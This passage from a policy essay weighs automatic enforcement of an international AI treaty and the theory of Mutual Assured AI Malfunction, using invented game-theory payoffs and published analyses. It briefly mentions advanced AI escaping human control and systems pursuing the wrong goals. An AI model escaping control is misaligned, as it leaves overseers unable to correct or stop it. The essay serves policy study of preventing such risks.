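All this assumes that the host obeys. At a hidden site without remote shutdown, an automatic rule obliges the host to stop but cannot force it to. If heat from the building shows that the chips are still running, the other members at least have a clear breach to respond to.

Chips with built-in mechanisms for checking or enforcing rules could remove the need for the host's cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two kinds of agreement based on such chips. In one, the chips only help states verify compliance, and states punish violations by other means. In the other, the parties agree on an international set of rules that the chips enforce. The parties would then make nearly the whole decision before any violation, so a badly written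 rule could stop permitted work everywhere at once.

### When a sensor error becomes an action

Automatic responses remove the person who might notice that an alarm makes no sense. In 1979 and 1980, American officers identified false warnings by checking other data. If a power meter could halt a data centre without human approval, a broken meter could halt one by mistake.

In the earlier example, monthly inspections of 500 sites produced 60 false alarms a year. If each caused an automatic halt, there would be more than one wrongful halt a week. Requiring a second, independent check with the same 1% error rate to confirm each alarm would reduce this to fewer than one a year, but more violators would escape. If each check catches 90% of violations, both will flag only 81%.

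Two automatic systems could also react to each other. Imagine that the United States and China each have a system that stops sharing monitoring data when the other side's data stop arriving. A damaged cable cuts off the data from one Chinese site. The American system stops sending data, and the Chinese system then withholds data from all its other sites. Within minutes, neither government can monitor the other's chips, although neither has broken the rules or decided to stop sharing data.

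Baker and colleagues list reciprocal non-compliance among the possible responses to a serious violation. It is a poor choice for an automatic response, because each side's non-compliance looks like a new violation to the other. A safer rule would never let a response ordered by the treaty trigger another response. It could also require a call between duty officers before any halt spreads beyond the original site.

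### Automatic halts and collective decisions on force

Reversible steps are the best candidates for automatic triggers, because a mistake does little harm and people can correct it. Sabotage and force need a human decision, because only people can weigh the risk of war or take into account that the accused has just offered to let inspectors in. The table shows one possible way to divide responses between automatic triggers and human decisions.

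| Response | How it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Any party's request | The inspectors finish, or the Council cancels it |
| Halt of up to 14 days | Refused entry, or two independent sensors | Expiry, or a clean inspection |
| Longer halt or sanctions | Majority vote without the accuser or the accused | A fixed date, unless members vote again |
| Sabotage or force | A larger majority, also without them | Inspectors confirm that the work has stopped |

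The last two rows require a Council with enough members outside the dispute, and the United States and China may never agree to let other countries authorise force against them. A more acceptable bargain might let both countries keep their vetoes over force and sanctions, but not over inspections and short halts. The Security Council already makes a similar distinction, since permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. In March 2026 it met to discuss Iran's nuclear programme after 11 members voted for the meeting, although Russia and China voted against it.

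No voting rule can physically prevent a powerful state from attacking alone, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The treaty could still make unilateral force less attractive if its promise not to retaliate covered only actions that the members had approved. The decision is hardest when the site is hidden, the host ignores the halt and the run has only hours left. The evidence about the remaining time would probably be poor, and an automatic attack on a nuclear power could start a war before anyone had checked that evidence, though some people who fear extinction would want an automatic attack even then.

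After a wrongful halt, the owner should get its money back without another vote. The articles of the MIRI draft provide for a review of Protective Actions but not for compensation after a mistake. On the earlier estimate of chip costs, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for two weeks wastes about $3 million. Sixty such mistakes a year would cost $180 million, and the second sensor would cut the expected annual cost to about $2 million, not counting losses to customers. Members could pay the compensation from a common fund.

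The rules on who pays should discourage abuse. The fund could pay for damage caused by genuine sensor errors, but an accuser that invented evidence would have to pay for the damage it caused. An owner that caused the halt by refusing entry without good reason would receive nothing. A review panel chosen before any dispute could decide which case applies within, say, 30 days, and neither side should be able to veto its findings.

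The panel should also find the cause of the error before anyone turns the trigger back on. Otherwise the same fault could cause another wrongful halt, much as NORAD's faulty chip caused a second false alert in June 1980.

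## Does a mutual threat of sabotage steady a crisis or invite a first strike?

Voting rules and automatic halts restrain only the governments that accept them. If two rivals have no treaty, or stop trusting the one they have, each must guess whether the other is about to sabotage its AI projects. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think the shared fear of sabotage would discourage reckless projects, while critics think it would tempt each side to attack first.

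The critics' worry comes from nuclear strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each of two governments would rather not fight but may strike because it thinks the other is about to. His example was a householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he expects the other to. Strategists call it crisis instability when each side gains by striking first and therefore fears that the other will.

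### A game of waiting and striking

Suppose two governments each have an AI project, and each can either wait or sabotage the other's project. The payoffs below are invented, and each government wants the highest payoff it can get.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 |
| This government strikes first | 6 |
| Both strike | 3 |
| The rival strikes first | 0 |

Let q be the probability this government assigns to its rival striking. Waiting is worth 10(1 − q), and striking is worth 6(1 − q) + 3q. Waiting is therefore better when q is below 4/7, or about 57%.

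If the payoff for striking first rises from 6 to 9, perhaps because a new cyberweapon can cripple the rival's project before the rival can respond, the limit drops to 25%. Peace is still the best outcome for both governments, and neither has become more hostile, but a much weaker suspicion is now enough to start a conflict.

Fear can also build up when neither government knows how tempted the other is to strike first. Suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival values a first strike at 11, a 25% chance that it values one at 9.5 and a 55% chance that it values one at 8. A government with a payoff of 11 always strikes. One with a payoff of 9.5 waits only if it thinks the chance of being struck is below 14%, so it strikes too. The chance of facing a strike is now 45%, which is above the 40% limit for a government with a payoff of 8, so all three kinds strike, even though the two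 that make up 80% of the probability would have preferred peace. A little reassurance could make a large difference. If the chance of a payoff of 11 were 10% instead of 20%, and the chance of a payoff of 8 were 65% instead of 55%, only governments with a payoff of 11 would strike.

A government might also attack because it expects to lose if it waits, even when it is sure its rival won't strike. Suppose waiting carries a 20% chance that the rival completes a superintelligence and leaves this government with nothing. Mutual waiting is then worth 8, and the chance of a rival strike above which striking first is the better choice falls from 57% to 40%. If the chance of losing the race rises to 40%, mutual waiting is worth no more than striking first, so even the slightest fear of an attack makes striking first the better choice.

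MAIM might deter governments from pursuing dangerous projects, which would make waiting safer, but it would also give each side more reason to expect an attack.

### The case for MAIM

The best argument for MAIM is that the threat of sabotage already exists. A government with sole control of a superintelligence might develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully. Even its allies would worry that it might lose control of the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that intelligence and cyber agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, so they would threaten such a project whether or not anyone recommended it.

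They would also have plenty of targets. Frontier training needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather put into the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to make the existing threat more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on how their responses would escalate and let others check their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds a better one. A government that expected rivals to attack such a project might choose a slower method. It might also come to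 prefer inspections to a constant threat, so MAIM could lead to a treaty.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper by Hendrycks and colleagues is unclear about whether mutual sabotage is a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters because governments might well sabotage each other's projects and still be worse off for having announced sabotage as a policy.

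### Can governments tell which projects are dangerous?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably track each other's AI progress. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data, which are harder to see, may matter just as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had trained far more cheaply than leading American models. Analysts would also have to follow many companies, some with several sites.

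Arnold gives examples of both kinds of error. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and set off a sabotage plan. Or they might miss a powerful new model design. More spying would also create problems, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology too. He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects to be attacked as soon as the other suspects a breakthrough.

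Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a doctrine can change how governments respond to an ambiguous report. At present, most governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this norm to shift, making it easier for leaders to justify disrupting a rival's project. That shift would also make a mistaken attack easier to justify. The proposed inspections would reduce such mistakes, but only if they were working before governments started to act on the threats.

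Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the long period of uncertainty is itself the main danger. She thinks fast, visible progress could be safer than slow, secretive progress, because rivals would be less likely to misjudge each other. Her argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of computing facilities, which Arnold doubts. Miles Brundage, in another chapter, expects speed to make developers cut corners on safety and security.

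### Unclear lines and sudden breakthroughs

AI systems improve in many small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step seems worth a war. A company could hand a little more of its research to AI systems each month without ever reaching an obvious point at which its rivals should act.

David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, makes a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe in their reply. He argues that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, so even a clear line would come too late.

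Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly what would count, and no one has brought down the American power grid. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce a superintelligence. If it turned out to be faster, governments could agree on an earlier line.

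If a jump takes "months to years", a government's response could come in time or too late. On the invented schedule used earlier, the government chooses its response on day 104. A three-month jump would have ended two weeks before then, while a one-year jump would leave 261 days to carry out the response. Drawing the line earlier would gain time, but more harmless projects would cross it, causing more false alarms.

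Brundage distinguishes a preemptive strike, which a government launches out of fear of its rival, from the threat of force against a state that has broken a written safety standard. To make the lines clearer, he would specify in advance what triggers each response and keep military threats for extreme cases. A government could then avoid attack by following known rules, whereas under MAIM its safety would depend partly on how frightened its rivals were.

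### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made this deterrence work and find that AI lacks most of them.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | The AI case, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| An attack crosses a clear line | AI progress is gradual |
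| The victim can see the attack coming | Rivals may hide projects or misjudge their power |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI attacks may be hard to trace |
| The victim's weapons survive | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost always works | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild |
| The weapons stay under control | Advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet follow MAIM's logic |

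Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong test. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while states under MAIM threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. The MAIM threat can therefore work even if nobody can trace the sabotage, and it doesn't depend on weapons that survive a first strike.

This is a good answer to the points about tracing and surviving attacks, but it doesn't help with detecting a project in time or sabotaging it reliably. It also gives critics a new argument. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain from striking first. MAIM calls for both sides to be ready to strike first.

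Suppose the victim can always retaliate by sabotaging its attacker's project, so that a first strike leaves both governments with 3. Striking is then worth 3 whatever the rival does, and waiting is worth 10(1 − q) + 3q, so waiting is better unless the government is certain of being attacked.

MAIM might have some of this stability, because destroying a data centre does not disarm the country that owns it. The victim would still have its missiles, and most of its hackers could still operate. A first strike would therefore gain the attacker less than the critics imply, unless the data centre also ran the victim's cyber forces or its AI was about to become powerful enough to prevent retaliation.

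### Would the threat stop a determined rival?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that a mutual threat of sabotage would steady a crisis. Their main argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a government loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

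Suppose the government gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 5 by racing, whatever the result. If sabotage works with probability s, racing is worth 100(1 − s) − 5 on average and halting is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if sabotage is more than 95% likely to work. If the saboteurs also impose a penalty of 50 whenever they succeed, the threshold falls to 63%. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be very reliable, since developers could rebuild their data centres, move a run elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

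The threat looks much stronger when the demand is smaller. If the government could keep a slower, inspected project worth 40, sabotage would need only a 55% chance of working to make accepting inspectors the better choice. Threats of sabotage would therefore probably do more to get inspectors into a site than to make a country give up advanced AI.

Mazarr recalls that he, Rehman and Mueller also objected that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that their intelligence wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They argued that a government could block any attack if it completed its superintelligence first, so it would have a reason to hurry. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

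The threat might also fail because the saboteur fears nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. But if that threat protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres from sabotage.

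Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that keeps racing. Mild sabotage would show the government that its rivals are serious. It might then avoid the riskiest methods, or move money from research to protecting its data centres. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it was hostile and could consider stronger measures.

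However, fortification is weak evidence of hostility. Any company with a valuable model has good reason to protect it from thieves and spies, and a threat of sabotage adds another reason. A government that defended its data centres for these reasons could make an attack more likely. MAIM's supporters advise against the most dramatic kinds of hardening, but governments that followed this advice would leave their most valuable computers exposed to a rival they distrust.

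### What do the formal models add?

Two 2026 RAND studies use game theory to examine whether rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks) could restrain themselves.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a two-stage model. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither state can observe the other's compliance directly.

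The model supports the obvious but neglected point that a government can't prove it is complying if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. Even when both states want restraint, it can fail if one doubts that the other will make its industry open enough to check. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds openness more costly, so RAND suggests that its rival might help pay for the monitoring.

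Punishment deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat, and this is the result most relevant to a crisis. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a cheat gains 10, the other side has a 50% chance of detecting the cheating, and a detected cheat then loses 2 in every later quarter until AGI arrives. If AGI has a chance h of arriving each quarter, the expected number of later quarters is (1 − h) ÷ h.

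| Chance of AGI each quarter | Expected later quarters | Expected punishment | Does it deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 | Yes |
| 9% | about 10 | about 10 | Barely |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | No |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | No |

Only the expected arrival of AGI differs between the rows; the weapons and their power are the same. RAND concludes that when AGI is close, only measures that affect a state's position after AGI could still deter cheating, and it recommends preparing them early. One possibility would be an agreement to share the benefits of AGI only with states that kept to the rules, though a state with a decisive lead might not care about losing its share.

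This model is useful for deciding how much monitoring a treaty needs, but it is of little use for assessing MAIM because RAND does not list sabotage among the states' choices. If states could attack, peaceful punishments would weaken as AGI approached, just as the temptation to strike grew.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models a single encounter between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which each can cooperate or sabotage the other. Both would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible once the model also includes dangers such as misuse, the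 spread of AI capabilities or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Root starts from a more pessimistic assumption than the game at the beginning of this section, in which a government prefers to wait if it trusts its rival to wait. Raising the first-strike payoff from 6 to 11 would turn that game into a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would no longer help. The two games differ on whether sabotaging a peaceful rival is worth more than peace. That depends on what leaders think AGI would give them and how they expect the victim to respond, so it can't be settled mathematically.

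Root's model has only two players, so it also leaves out third countries. Hendrycks and Khoja raise the case of a state such as Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a state would have little for others to sabotage in return.

Fear of war could deter a first strike. Suppose a first strike is worth 11 but carries a 20% chance of starting a war that leaves the attacker with nothing. The strike is then worth only 8.8, less than peace, and the government waits as long as it puts the chance of a rival strike below 29%. Two governments that took this danger seriously might need only fairly light inspections and penalties to keep an agreement, because neither would want to restart the race.

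RAND's model partly supports this argument. A state is less inclined to cause a catastrophe if it expects to suffer from it too, but detection is still needed to deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first. Governments that keep a treaty because they fear war may also be too afraid of war to enforce it.

### Could states make AI dominance less frightening?

Governments would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AGI project if they did not expect to lose everything when the project succeeded. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably won't give any country the power to defeat a nuclear-armed state.

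An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying, disabling or intercepting nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stocks at the same time, in an operation it could not test beforehand. Even with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide nuclear devices in the attacker's country.

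Fearon uses North Korea to show what this protection is worth. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. An AGI that made a country much richer would not change this. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, which might take a long time or fail, but also that the race could raise the risk of conflict.

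Fearon makes a strong case against the idea that the first country with AGI could safely conquer its rivals, but his case is less reassuring about a crisis. He concedes that fear on both sides could lead to nuclear war if leaders thought a first strike had become more likely to work, and that efforts to restore the balance could create new dangers. Leaders may also wrongly believe that a decisive AI weapon exists. Fearon takes no position on the danger of a superintelligence that nobody controls.

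Karl Mueller focuses on what could stop a frightened government from attacking its rival's AI projects. The editors of the same collection say his three strategies are to protect the projects so that an attack seems likely to fail, to threaten retaliation, and to offer something that makes peace more attractive. In the table, each strategy changes the payoffs of the original game, again by invented amounts.

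| Strategy | Change in payoffs | Highest feared chance of a strike at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57% |
| Protection | Striking first falls from 6 to 4; being struck rises from 0 to 2 | 86% |
| Retaliation | Striking first falls from 6 to 3 | 70% |
| Inducements | Both waiting rises from 10 to 12 | 67% |

Protection works best here because it makes a first strike less useful to the attacker and less disastrous for the victim. Retaliation can be impractical because a government may not know whom to punish for a covert cyberattack. A government could also offer inducements, such as sharing technology or opening some sites to visitors, but it might fear helping a rival catch up.

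Mazarr would combine several of these methods in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would watch each other's progress closely. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would protect its data centres, power supplies and other essential services so that no single attack could cripple them.

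Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with progress in some fields years ahead of others. Neither side would then face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. He says Chinese experts do not currently seem to expect such a moment. He also concedes that leaders might behave very differently if a single decisive threshold appeared, and a promise not to attack would be hard to trust then.

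RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The plan aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

These proposals could calm a government that mainly fears a rival's power. They offer much less to one that fears human extinction, because a well-protected data centre can still produce a superintelligence that nobody controls. For that government, the ability to stop a dangerous run may be worth some extra risk of conflict.

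Some kinds of protection would also make a treaty harder to enforce. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would help it survive an attack but make it harder for inspectors to count chips and find undeclared runs. Stronger defences and spare power supplies at declared sites would cause fewer problems, because inspectors could still see what the data centres are doing. Combining this kind of protection with inspections would reduce both the temptation to attack and the chance of a false alarm.
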